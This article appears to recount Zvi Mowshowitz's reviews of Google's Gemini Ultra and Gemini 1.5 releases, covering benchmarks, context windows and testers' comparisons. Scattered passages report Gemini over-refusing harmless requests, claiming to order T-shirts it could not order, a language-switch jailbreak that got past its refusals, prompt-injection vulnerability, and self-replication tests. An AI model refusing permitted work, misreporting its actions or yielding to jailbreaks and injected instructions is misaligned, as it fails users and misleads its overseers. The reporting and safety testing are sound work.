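# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google's Gemini Ultra and Gemini 1.5 releases, February 2024

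## Mowshowitz, Gemini and GPT-4 before February 2024

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google announced in December 2023 to compete with GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. In February 2024 Google opened the largest Gemini model to paying users and, a week later, announced a successor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, had early access to both and thought more highly of the first than most other testers did. In August 2023 he had expected Google to overtake OpenAI within months, and in December he harshly criticized the way Google claimed to have done so.

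### A newsletter with two concerns

Mowshowitz publishes his newsletter on Substack and copies his posts to a WordPress blog and to LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk read and argue. The core of the newsletter is a numbered weekly round-up of AI news. A typical issue, *AI #50* (2024), opens with what language models are and are not good for, then covers image generation, deepfakes, jobs and regulation, and, near the end, the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) and the fear of human extinction.

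"Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's term for the everyday practical usefulness of present AI systems, which he welcomes. He also thinks that companies racing toward more capable AI may build something that kills everyone. In *AI #27* (2023), he reconciled these views by arguing that nobody should yet build new foundation models (the large general models that underlie AI products) or otherwise advance AI capabilities. For nearly everything else, including better mundane utility, he wrote that "it is and remains time to build." GPT-4 itself worried him little. If OpenAI let anyone download and run it, he expected plenty of ordinary harm but almost certainly not the end of the world.

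Mowshowitz therefore saw a Google model at GPT-4's level as both a useful tool and another entrant in a race he wanted to slow down. His Gemini reviews mostly treat the model as a tool. In *The Third Gemini* (2024), he wrote that he had looked for ways the model could be useful and had not tried to make it fail. He also had a financial stake in Google's success. In August 2023 he told readers that he had long been "overweight Google", meaning that he held more of its shares than a market-wide portfolio would.

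### Tokens, context windows and benchmarks

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Google's *Our next-generation model* (2024) explains that images, audio, video and computer code also break down into tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The question, any documents the user adds, and the conversation so far must all fit in it. A user with a document longer than the window must cut it or feed it in piece by piece.

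Developers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, reviewed the February release in *Google's Gemini Advanced* (2024), published in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He offered "tasting notes" instead of benchmark scores, which he gave two reasons for distrusting. Developers can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. Many benchmarks also consist of trivia or reasoning puzzles that don't resemble what people use a chatbot for.

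GPT-4 was the model to beat on these tests. Willison (2024), in *8th February 2024*, quoted Mollick's statement that it had dominated "for well over a year" with no other model coming particularly close. GPT-4 had been public for just under eleven months, but Mollick was right about its rivals. Until Gemini, it was the only model of its class that people could study.

### The forecast of August 2023

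Google's chatbot in the summer of 2023 was Bard, which Mowshowitz said "still sucks", but he expected Gemini to be much better. He reported in *AI #27* that Google was planning to deploy Gemini in December. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events, put the probability of a release before the end of the year at 82%. They gave a similar probability to Gemini being superior to GPT-4 when it came out, and Mowshowitz expected both to happen.

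According to reports at the time, Google would reach five times GPT-4's pretraining compute by the end of 2023 and twenty times by the end of 2024. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Mowshowitz responded, roughly, that this was what one would expect of a company with Google's resources, and that people who had been paying attention should already have taken it into account.

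The forecast was about half true. Google released a Gemini model in December, but it was the middle-sized one, which Mowshowitz placed clearly behind GPT-4. Google did not release the largest model, which had a claim to rival GPT-4, until February. "Gemini" in the forecast could mean either model, but the largest is the more natural reading. On that reading, he was right about the direction but some weeks too early on the date. It is harder to settle whether the model was superior to GPT-4 on release.

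### The December announcement

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023. The next day, Mowshowitz posted *Gemini 1.0* (2023), a long commentary on the announcement, on LessWrong. He took most of his material from the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team.

The Gemini family had three sizes, of which Ultra was the largest and meant for the hardest tasks. Pro was less capable but cheaper and faster, and Google put it into Bard immediately. Nano was small enough to run on a phone and came in two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Google did not disclose the sizes of Pro and Ultra. Mowshowitz thought a chart of the models' relative performance gave a "massive hint", since the sizes of both Nano versions were public. A reader extrapolated from them and got about 13 billion parameters for Pro and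 26 billion for Ultra. That would make Ultra only eight times the size of the larger Nano, and the reader rejected the result as absurd.

All the models had a context window of 32,768 tokens, or about 24,000 words. To test whether Ultra could use the whole window, Google's researchers put pairs of labels and values at the start of a text, added long filler, and then asked for the value that matched one label. Ultra answered correctly 98% of the time. This is a fairly easy test because it requires only a lookup, not reasoning about the text. Mowshowitz accepted the figure but complained that the window was too short. It was shorter than those of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and he thought Google's methods could handle a longer one. He expected it to grow rapidly. Ten weeks later, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window about thirty times as long.

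Mowshowitz also saw a reason for Google to hold Ultra back and release Pro first. He thought Pro was too weak to be dangerous, and that releasing it gave Google an enormous trial run it could use to tune the stronger model. He called this the biggest safety precaution in the announcement, though Google did not describe it as one.

### "4.03 GPTs"

Google claimed that Ultra had set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks. To see how large the improvement was, Mowshowitz averaged the scores on the eight text benchmarks for which Google also listed a score for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model.

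| Benchmark | Content | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 90.04 | 87.29 | 70 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 94.4 | 92.0 | 57.1 |
| MATH | Harder school mathematics | 53.2 | 52.9 | 34.1 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 83.6 | 83.1 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval | Python coding | 74.4 | 67.0 | 48.1 |
| Natural2Code | Python coding, problems not on the web | 74.9 | 73.9 | 62.3 |
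| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 82.4 | 80.9 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense multiple choice | 87.8 | 95.3 | 85.5 |
| Average | | 80.1 | 79.05 | 61 |

He then converted the averages to a scale with GPT-3.5 at 3.5 and GPT-4 at 4, so that half a unit equals 18.05 points. Ultra's lead of 1.05 points over GPT-4 is 0.03 of a unit, which puts it at 4.03 "GPTs". He raised this to 4.1, reasoning that a point gained near the top of a scale counts for more and assuming that Google had not picked the benchmarks to suit its results.

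It is a joke with a serious use, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* page now includes a similar but much more careful index that combines over 45 benchmarks. The joke's result is also fairly robust, since no reasonable choice of scores or tests moves Ultra far from GPT-4. Ultra comes out at 4.01 with the MMLU scores that both models got under the older, simpler procedure, and at 4.06 without HellaSwag, the one test in the table where it scored below GPT-4.

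Google's researchers used HellaSwag to show how fragile benchmark scores are. They gave Ultra a hundred extra training steps on website extracts that matched the benchmark's training set, and its score rose to 96.0%. The implication was that GPT-4 had been trained on similar material, though Mowshowitz found Ultra's original score disappointing even if so. The coding results raise a similar doubt about Ultra's scores. Ultra led GPT-4 by 7.4 points on HumanEval, whose problems are available online, but by only one point on Natural2Code, which Google wrote itself and kept off the web. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but so could the age of GPT-4's HumanEval score, which Google took from an earlier OpenAI publication. Google measured GPT-4's Natural2Code score itself in November 2023.

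### The uneven comparison on MMLU

The result Google promoted most was Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU. Ultra was the first model to exceed the benchmark's estimate for human experts, 89.8%, and Google compared its score with the previous record, GPT-4's 86.4%. Mowshowitz was sarcastic about how narrowly the score cleared both 90% and the human estimate. The larger problem was that the two models had been tested under different conditions.

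GPT-4's 86.4% came from the usual "5-shot" procedure, in which the model sees five sample questions with their answers and then answers the real question once. For Ultra's 90.04%, Google had the model write out 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted. Otherwise, Google used the single answer the model rated most likely, with no written reasoning. Google's researchers devised this rule and chose the threshold for "enough" using a separate set of questions.

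They also ran or collected matching figures for both models, which they printed in the same report:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single most likely answer, Google's own run | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains of reasoning, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra is ahead in the last row only. Google's researchers did set the threshold separately for each model, so GPT-4 could also benefit from the method, and they openly published the table in which Mowshowitz found the problem. The five-point jump is also real. It means that when Ultra's 32 attempts agreed, they were usually right, and when they disagreed, its first guess was the better choice. But a user who types a question into a chatbot gets one attempt, and for one attempt the evidence put GPT-4 level with Ultra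 or slightly ahead. Mowshowitz wished that Google would sell him the 32-sample version as an option. He added that GPT-4, with inventive prompting, could apparently reach 89%.

On GSM8K, as on MMLU, Google's table compares scores obtained by different methods. Ultra's GSM8K score comes from a majority vote over 32 answers, and GPT-4's from a prompt with five examples. Mowshowitz relayed the reaction of the investor Joey Krug, who thought Google had fudged all the benchmarks.

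Mowshowitz wrote that he watches how honestly DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reports its capabilities because he thinks this indicates how committed it is to safety, and he saw "worrying signs". The safety measures Google listed in the report bothered him less. They dealt with everyday harms, which he thought was the right focus for a model with no frightening new capabilities.

### The video, and a correction

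Google had also published a demonstration video in which a person shows Gemini drawings and objects and asks about them aloud, and the model seems to watch and reply in real time. Google's staff had actually given the model still photographs and typed prompts, and assembled the video afterwards. In one scene the tester lays out pictures of the sun, Saturn and Earth and asks only whether the order is right. In the typed prompt, staff had told the model to consider the distance from the sun and explain its reasoning.

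In his original post, Mowshowitz doubted that the video was a fake. A reader objected in the comments that it was a dramatic re-enactment of something much duller, and he replied that this was more fake than he had realised. He then put a notice at the top of the post, and under the question of whether Google had faked the video he wrote, "Yes. Just yes." The correction lowered his opinion of Google's honesty but barely changed his opinion of the model, since the video had bored him even when he thought it was real.

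In December, Mowshowitz expected GPT-4 Turbo, the newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, to stay ahead in practical work with text. He found it odd that Google had published no head-to-head human ratings of Ultra against GPT-4. Google had the talent and the money, but he thought its weakness was being a giant company whose internal processes slow down or derail new products. He thought Google was a long way from beating OpenAI but was the first rival that "might be in the game".

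### His writings of February 2024

He returned to the question four times in February 2024, once he could use the models himself:

- **8 February:** *AI #50* has his first impressions of Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot that runs on Ultra.
- **15 February:** *The Third Gemini* compares his experience with that of other testers. He sent it out less than half an hour before Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, news that Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI*, reported at ten that morning, New York time. He forgot to copy the post to LessWrong until the following week.
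- **21 February:** The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz* is a long podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, which turns to Gemini in its first minutes. The release date comes from the episode list on Podm8.
- **About 22 February:** Mowshowitz's *The One and a Half Gemini* (2024) covers Gemini 1.5 Pro. He had promised it for "later this week" in the late LessWrong copy of the previous post, and he mentions the trouble over Gemini's image generator, which broke out that same week.

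## 8 to 15 February 2024: his tests of Gemini Advanced and those of others

On 8 February 2024, Google renamed its chatbot Bard as Gemini and began selling a stronger version called Gemini Advanced. Hsiao (2024), the vice president in charge of the product, set out the terms in *Bard becomes Gemini*. The free chatbot would keep using Gemini Pro. Gemini Advanced used Gemini Ultra, worked only in English, and cost $19.99 a month after two free months. The price included two terabytes of online storage and other benefits that Google already sold for $10 a month. Mowshowitz was already paying for those, so he estimated the chatbot cost him closer to $10 a month than $20.

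Google also released a phone app for Android in the United States and promised iPhone access within weeks. Five extensions let the chatbot fetch information from other Google services, including Gmail, Maps, Flights and YouTube. Hsiao claimed that outside raters in blind evaluations had preferred Gemini Advanced to its leading rivals, but she gave no figures and did not say what the raters had asked.

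### How he tested it

Before the launch, someone had asked Mowshowitz to try Gemini Advanced and send feedback. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his contact was candid and never tried to oversell the model. He supposed he had been asked because he could keep a confidence and give useful comments, and because a detailed review on release day can affect how people see a product. So Google had some choice over who published first. Mowshowitz and Ethan Mollick, who both had early access, judged the model more favorably than most people who had to wait for it, though they'd also had longer to get used to it.

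Mowshowitz assumed that plenty of others would try to trip Gemini Advanced up or make it do harm. He therefore gave it the questions he would have asked a chatbot that day anyway, mostly requests to explain something or find a fact. In the interview, he parodied trick questions with a word problem in which apples and oranges pass through a juggling act and end up in a salad. He writes in *The Third Gemini* that he is less of a power user than readers might think. His queries are fairly simple, he puts little effort into wording them, and he mostly doesn't write code.

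In one test, he asked Gemini a question every paragraph or two about a technical paper he had long meant to read. The paper was on DPO, a method of training language models on people's preferences between answers. Gemini's answers matched the level of his questions and seemed to reflect the paper's contents, though he hadn't given it the paper. This was a realistic way to test Gemini as a tutor, but it was a weak test of accuracy because a reader who needs a paper explained would have trouble noticing a wrong explanation.

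The party guest list is better evidence, because Mowshowitz could check it and compiling it by hand would have been tedious. He had invited people to a party, and their replies were in separate emails. He asked Gemini for a list of everyone who had accepted and got a correct one, which he could print and give to whoever was at the door. He called it his eureka moment with the email connection.

Gemini did less well with Google Maps. In one chat, it gave him three different travel times between Berkeley and San Francisco airport within three questions. He said he preferred this to a model that repeats its first answer merely to be consistent, though at most one of the three times could have been right for a given departure. Gemini was also inconsistent about the weather, at times able to report it and then repeatedly unable to.

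He also liked a button that searched the web for support for an answer and highlighted in green the statements it had found a source for. But he most valued that Gemini told him what he wanted to know with less padding. It was good at inferring from a question what the person asking did and didn't understand, and he found GPT-4 "pretty dense" about that.

### The verdict in *AI #50*

*AI #50*, published on launch day, reviewed Gemini Advanced favorably. Mowshowitz thought the underlying model seemed better than GPT-4, and Gemini Advanced had become his default for most queries. He planned to pay for both Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT, and wasn't sure which he would keep if he could have only one. He recommended Gemini Advanced to people with everyday needs who were content to use it as Google intended. Anyone who wanted to customize a chatbot or use it in unusual ways would have a harder time.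 Unlike ChatGPT, Gemini didn't let users write standing instructions or build their own versions of the chatbot.

He also said Gemini seemed excellent for code, though it is unclear what he based this on. He remarked elsewhere in the same issue that he hadn't been asking GPT-4 for code, and a week later he dropped code from his list of Gemini's advantages. The new list had good explanations and factual answers, speed, no message limit, and links to Gmail and Maps. The last two describe the service more than the model. He had never hit ChatGPT's message limit himself, but he thought the faster replies made a big difference to his working day.

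### Refusing, explaining and declining to guess

Refusals were his biggest complaint. Gemini declined politely but too often, and another week of use didn't change his mind. Other testers had the same problem. Mollick, writing in One Useful Thing, found that Gemini wrote dark fiction more readily than GPT-4 but refused to explain nuclear bombs through Taylor Swift's albums, which GPT-4 did. The YouTube channel AI Explained, in its review *Gemini Ultra* (2024), showed that Gemini refused to explain a harmless meme because it contained faces. After the reviewer scribbled over the faces, it explained the joke correctly. The restrictions could also be bypassed. When the reviewer asked how to hot-wire a car, Gemini refused in English but gave full instructions in Arabic.

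Mowshowitz also disliked that Gemini often explained how to do a task when he wanted it to do the task. Gemini told Mollick that it was ordering him T-shirts, which it could not do, and kept saying that the work was under way.

Mowshowitz's third complaint was that Gemini avoided giving estimates. He often wants a rough number or a probability from a chatbot, and he wrote that when Gemini was unsure, "good luck getting it to guess". He compared it to a doctor who says it could be cancer but won't say whether the chance is nearer 1% or 90%. He learned to take such questions elsewhere. Models still differed widely in a related habit in autumn 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, according to Huxiu's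 Chinese news report *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026). But that measure counts a guess as a fault, whereas Mowshowitz wanted estimates that were understood to be uncertain.

### What other testers found

A week after the launch, Mowshowitz collected other people's verdicts in *The Third Gemini*. He was surprised to find so few careful comparisons, and most of those were less favorable than his own.

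AI Explained had tried each prompt many times on both chatbots. One was a trick question in which the user says he owns three cars today and sold two last year, then asks how many he owns today. Gemini offers three drafts of each answer, and it gave the answer as one in all three. GPT-4 answered three and explained that last year's sales made no difference. The reviewer then gave both models a fairly hard mathematics question with steps to follow. Gemini got it right every time, while GPT-4 got it wrong about half the time.

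Mowshowitz called the car answer embarrassing but cared more about the mathematics result, since he would rather have a model that is reliable when he is trying to get a right answer. He combined the two results in a way that could mislead a reader, because they came from different questions. AI Explained didn't report how Gemini did on the car question with steps to follow, or on the mathematics question without them. Gemini's win over GPT-4 on one guided problem therefore can't show that guidance fixes the kind of mistake it made about the cars.

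The result most favorable to Gemini came from a user called Rcrsv, who ran a week of prompts from his GPT-4 history through Gemini Advanced. The prompts were detailed requirements for pieces of Python and JavaScript code. He judged Gemini better on 22 of 26, usually because it did in one attempt what had taken GPT-4 several. Luck is a poor explanation, since a result that lopsided would occur only about once in 3,700 tries if each prompt were a coin toss. But he knew which model had written which answer, and the test covered only one programmer's style of request. Another user in the same collection, Nikita Sokolsky, found that Gemini refused complicated coding questions that GPT-4 solved well.

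Mowshowitz liked this test and urged others to copy it. He pointed out that it is slightly unfair to Gemini, because people write prompts to suit the model they are used to.

The most detailed comparison came from a Reddit user who spent several days on it and judged that GPT-4 Turbo won five categories to four.

| Category | Better | The tester's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini sometimes succeeds where GPT-4 Turbo fails, but less often |
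| Coding | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini explains better and makes more mistakes |
| Made-up facts | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini also can't search the web properly |
| Refusals | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini declines more tasks |
| Languages, images and add-ons | GPT-4 Turbo | "for now" |
| Creative writing | Gemini Advanced | Far ahead |
| Conversation | Gemini Advanced | Seems more human and more intelligent |
| Speed | Gemini Advanced | Two to three times faster, after a long initial pause |
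| Message limit | Gemini Advanced | None |

The score makes Gemini look closer to GPT-4 Turbo than it was, because it counts speed, message limits and add-ons, which are properties of the service rather than the model. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo leads four to two, and the tester thought it won in the most important areas. He also found the smaller Gemini Pro slightly better than Ultra at reasoning and coding, which is odd if Ultra was Google's best model. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Google had launched early. He agreed with the tester about the refusals and logical blunders, but said he would accept somewhat less accurate code in return for better explanations, because he wants to understand what he is doing.

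Some of the shorter reviews relied on a single favorite question. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, plays rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot, has it go first every round, and then asks why he keeps winning. Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company, asked what the third of three sisters in a room is doing if one is reading and another is playing a match of chess. GPT-4 answered that she was playing chess too. Gemini missed this, as did one of Mowshowitz's readers, who had pictured the second sister playing online. Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, had trouble finding any simple task that one model could obviously do and the other couldn't.

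Mowshowitz also polled his readers twice, once about general use and once about code. By his summary, many more people preferred GPT-4 than preferred Gemini in both polls, though a majority thought Gemini was at least roughly as good. The code poll lacked his usual option for people who only want to see the result, so some of its votes may have come from people with no real opinion. He conceded that his own preference looked "quirky", but still put the two models on roughly the same level, with any gap far smaller than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

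Mollick had used Gemini for over a month, and his opinion fell between Mowshowitz's and the critics'. He thought it was clearly in GPT-4's class. He found it better at explanations and at working with images and search, but worse at using code and at some hard verbal tasks, such as writing a sestina (a poem with a strict pattern of repeated line endings). It was also too helpful for his teaching prompts, which he had to rewrite because it kept giving students answers they were meant to work out themselves. He found its work with email close to magical at its best, but it still invented some details and at times acted as if it couldn't use Maps. He thought most people would be fine with either chatbot and went on using both.

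Mollick also found Gemini Advanced strong in its explanations and its connection to Google's services, the two points that mattered most to Mowshowitz, so Mowshowitz probably didn't imagine those strengths. Mollick didn't think they made it a better model, though.

### Ordinary queries and trick questions

Mowshowitz thought that he and the critics could both be right. He found it believable that Gemini won when Google's raters compared it with GPT-4 one query at a time, but lost on broad sets of demanding tests. He suggested this could happen because a model had learned to use every fact it is given. That normally works, since people usually mention facts that matter, but it leads to mistakes when somebody mentions two cars sold last year only to mislead the model.

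The kind of trick that fooled Gemini gives some support for this. Understanding AI's *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced* (2024) reported that Gemini answered that a pound of bricks weighed the same as two pounds of feathers, while ChatGPT got this right. The riddle had circulated online a year earlier, when GPT-3.5 was failing it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?* (2024) suggested that OpenAI had spent the intervening months fixing ChatGPT's answers to the questions people like to use as tests, and that Google hadn't done the same for Gemini. If so, famous riddles exaggerate the difference in reasoning between the two. The same newsletter noted that satisfied users rarely post about their experience, which would make the online reaction look worse than the typical experience.

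Gemini also did poorly on an everyday task, proofreading. Understanding AI added about a dozen spelling and grammar mistakes to an article and asked each chatbot to find them. ChatGPT typically caught three to five and Gemini one or two. Gemini also reported errors that weren't there. The reviewer already used ChatGPT to proofread before publishing, so this is the sort of task on which, by Mowshowitz's argument, Gemini should do about as well as ChatGPT. The reviewer found no task on which Gemini was clearly ahead.

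Many of the failures in AI Explained's video were on ordinary tasks as well. Given faulty code, GPT-4 fixed it at the first attempt, while Gemini defended a wrong answer with the claim that the even numbers up to 7 add up to 18 (the sum is 12). When the reviewer asked for a school quiz on probability, Gemini set up one problem correctly but marked the wrong answer as right. When he asked for a travel time from Britain's second most populous city, it started from London. He saw no evidence for switching from GPT-4, but he found Gemini faster and advised people to try it on their own work. Mowshowitz classed this video with the wide-ranging tests that he expected Gemini to lose, but people also ask chatbots for school quizzes and travel times every day.

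The mechanism he describes, in which the model assumes every detail matters, will sometimes cause errors outside trick questions too. People often include irrelevant details in emails and requests without meaning to set a trap.

His own experience can't settle which model was stronger. He was a single user who knew which model he was talking to, and he had little evidence for his verdict on code. He told The Cognitive Revolution that after switching he tried Gemini first, stopped if the answer was good enough, and turned to other models only when he got frustrated. He had also stopped asking Gemini for the things it did badly. With those habits, he would seldom see GPT-4 improve on an adequate Gemini answer, and his satisfaction with Gemini would tend to grow whichever model was stronger.

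One of his readers ran a small test of Gemini and ChatGPT on everyday questions and reported the results under the post. The two did about equally well on general knowledge. Gemini was better at search and seemed much better on travel, but the details of its trip plan turned out to be implausible. It also made one clear factual error that ChatGPT avoided. The reader slightly preferred Gemini for daily use and decided to keep both for now.

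The evidence from ordinary use makes Mowshowitz's preference reasonable for someone who mostly wants things explained and relies heavily on Gmail, but it gives little reason to think that Gemini was better on everyday queries in general. A proper test of that claim would have had a few dozen people with different jobs repeat Rcrsv's method with the models' names hidden. The nearest public equivalent was the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between anonymous answers, but it had no score for Gemini Advanced on launch day.

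## 15 to 22 February 2024: his reading of the Gemini 1.5 report and the million-token window

Mowshowitz's post on Gemini Advanced was out of date within half an hour. On 15 February Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model that it said performed about as well as Ultra 1.0 while using less compute. In *The One and a Half Gemini* Mowshowitz called it "truly bizarre" to start charging for one model and then announce a nearly equal one a week later. On The Cognitive Revolution he suggested, stressing that it was only a guess, that separate teams had been working under separate pressures and that Google hadn't wanted to delay a consumer product to match an experimental one.

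The main attraction of the new model was its context window. Google planned to offer 128,000 tokens as standard, the same as GPT-4 Turbo. A limited group of developers and business customers could try 1 million, enough for about 700,000 words, 11 hours of audio or an hour of video. In research, Google had tested up to 10 million tokens of text. Willison (2024) noted in *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video* that the previous record was 200,000 tokens, held by Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Mowshowitz wrote that a million tokens would hold any single document he had ever asked a model to examine, or a whole year of his AI columns. At that point, Gemini Advanced's web page let him upload only a photo.

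### What mixture of experts explains

Google attributed much of the model's efficiency to a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, each token passes through two kinds of layer. An attention layer compares the token with others in the context and draws information from the relevant ones. A feed-forward layer then processes the token by itself. A mixture-of-experts model typically replaces the feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. If a layer has eight equal experts and the router picks two, the layer does about a quarter of the work it would do with all eight running. The model can therefore store as much as a large network while doing less computation for each token.

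This doesn't explain the long window, because the experts handle each token separately and so don't reduce the number of comparisons between tokens. With full attention, the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the length. Going from 128,000 tokens to a million gives the feed-forward layers about 7.8 times as much work, but gives attention about 61 times as many pairs. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that people often overestimate how much compute attention needs, because the feed-forward layers account for most of the compute at ordinary lengths. At hundreds of thousands of tokens, though, attention takes most of the compute.

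Google's only explanation for the longer window was "a series of machine learning innovations". Sholto Douglas of DeepMind partly credited TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the fast connections between them. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques that have since made long windows practical across the industry. Some compute attention more efficiently, skip some pairs of tokens or spread a long text over many chips. Others shrink the record that a model keeps of earlier tokens, or change how it represents their positions. It is unknown which of these Google used in 1.5 Pro. When Labenz asked what was behind the leap from 1.0 to 1.5, Mowshowitz said he definitely didn't know. He supposed that Google had always intended to use mixture of experts and hadn't got around to it. He thought GPT-4 probably had the same design.

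### One needle and a hundred

Google's main evidence that the model could use its window was the needle-in-a-haystack test. Testers hide a short statement in a long text, ask the model for it, and repeat this with different text lengths and hiding places. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the statement 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens.

The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market* (2024) objected that this was just an expensive word search, which Ctrl+F does more efficiently. Mowshowitz had already answered that complaint in February, when people made it about a tester who got very specific answers from a 500,000-token biology textbook. He replied that ordinary search is painfully slow or doesn't work at all in many situations. His reply defends the product well but the test poorly, because a model can score 99% on finding a planted sentence and still be bad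 at combining what it reads.

In a harder version of the test, the model must retrieve 100 different hidden needles at once. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, reported that 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4 Turbo at short lengths and stayed fairly steady up to a million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's performance declined faster, and its context window was limited to 128,000 tokens.

In May 2024, Mowshowitz returned to this result in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a much longer post on an expanded edition of Google's technical report. He assumed that a model had to find all 100 needles to pass, under which GPT-4 Turbo's score of about 50% would be very good, because a model that finds each needle 99.3% of the time, independently, finds all 100 about half the time. But recall normally means the share of items found. If Google used it that way, GPT-4 Turbo missed about half the needles, and Gemini's lead was much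 more important than he suggested.

### Kalamang from one book

Google's most striking example was translation into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The linguist Eline Visser had written a 573-page grammar of the language. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book gives a model that grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English. The model must then translate new sentences.

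The benchmark uses ChrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation. Nearly correct words earn credit, which suits a language with many word endings. 1.5 Pro scored 58.3 when translating from English into Kalamang, compared with 45.8 for the best earlier model and 57.0 for a person who had learned from the same materials.

The lead over the person is too small to mean anything. When Shaw, Mee and colleagues repeated the task with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), they got 58.2, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lead over the earlier model is much larger, but the million-token window explains little of it. *MiniMax-01* (2025) puts the task with the full book at about 133,000 tokens. Other models split text differently, so their counts will differ, but the task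 plainly uses a small part of a million tokens.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested which part of the book helped with translation. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller relative of 1.5 Pro, the book's example sentences and word pairs separately from its grammatical explanations. They scored the results with ChrF++, a variant of ChrF that also counts matching words, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

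| Material in the context window | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for all of the gain in translation into English and most of the gain into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attributed the rest to vocabulary, since scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. They also trained a small translation model on the examples for an hour on a single graphics chip. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book.

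Shaw and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4.1. It scored 17.4 on ChrF without materials, 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with both. They also tested it on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria, using more natural and complicated sentences. Its scores fell to between 18 and 24, and native speakers rarely judged its translations to be as fluent as a native's. A linguist who worked from the same grammar and dictionary did no better. Google's claim that the model learns about as well as a person therefore holds up fairly well, but neither learns to translate harder sentences well.

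In February, Mowshowitz repeated Dean's account of Kalamang with little comment. In May he noticed that, in Google's results, the second half of the grammar book was essentially worthless to the model, which amused and puzzled him. Aycock and colleagues' work, published that September, suggests this was because further chapters of explanation add little once the model has enough examples and vocabulary.

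### His reading of the report in February and in May

Mowshowitz told his readers there was "no need to read" the technical report because everything in it was straightforward. He dismissed the safety section nearly as quickly, saying that Google had followed its procedure and had given no further details of its methods. The safety scores were similar to those of Gemini 1.0 Pro, and he didn't think the tests offered much insight.

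In his May post he also found "no important surprises", but this time he went through the report section by section. Google now described its safety process in some detail, from an assessment of possible harms to a final review by an internal council. He asked where the results were for three of the steps: attacks by Google's own testers, tests by outsiders, and checks by a separate department. Some appeared later in the report. Google had tested whether the model could copy itself and survive without human help, and the model completed 56% of the intermediate steps but never the whole task. Tests of hacking and of knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons showed nothing worrying.

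The results for prompt injection did bother him. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. He called the numbers "not reassuring" for a chatbot people were supposed to connect to their email, and judged both versions of Gemini highly vulnerable, though he credited Google for not hiding the result. He still concluded that the process seemed robust and that he was happy with what Google had done. His February complaint was therefore mainly about disclosure, and Google had partly addressed it.

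He did not want the same openness about how Google built the model, and was "actively happy" that the report said very little about architecture and training data. This fits his wider views, since outsiders can use details of safety tests to check a company's work, but training details help its competitors catch up.

### What early users found

Mowshowitz had access to 1.5 Pro through Google's developer site, but after a week he hadn't run enough queries to be confident in an opinion. His tentative verdict, "quite good", relied on other people's trials. He had seen one developer's praise because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reposted it, and he warned that this might involve "some favorable selection".

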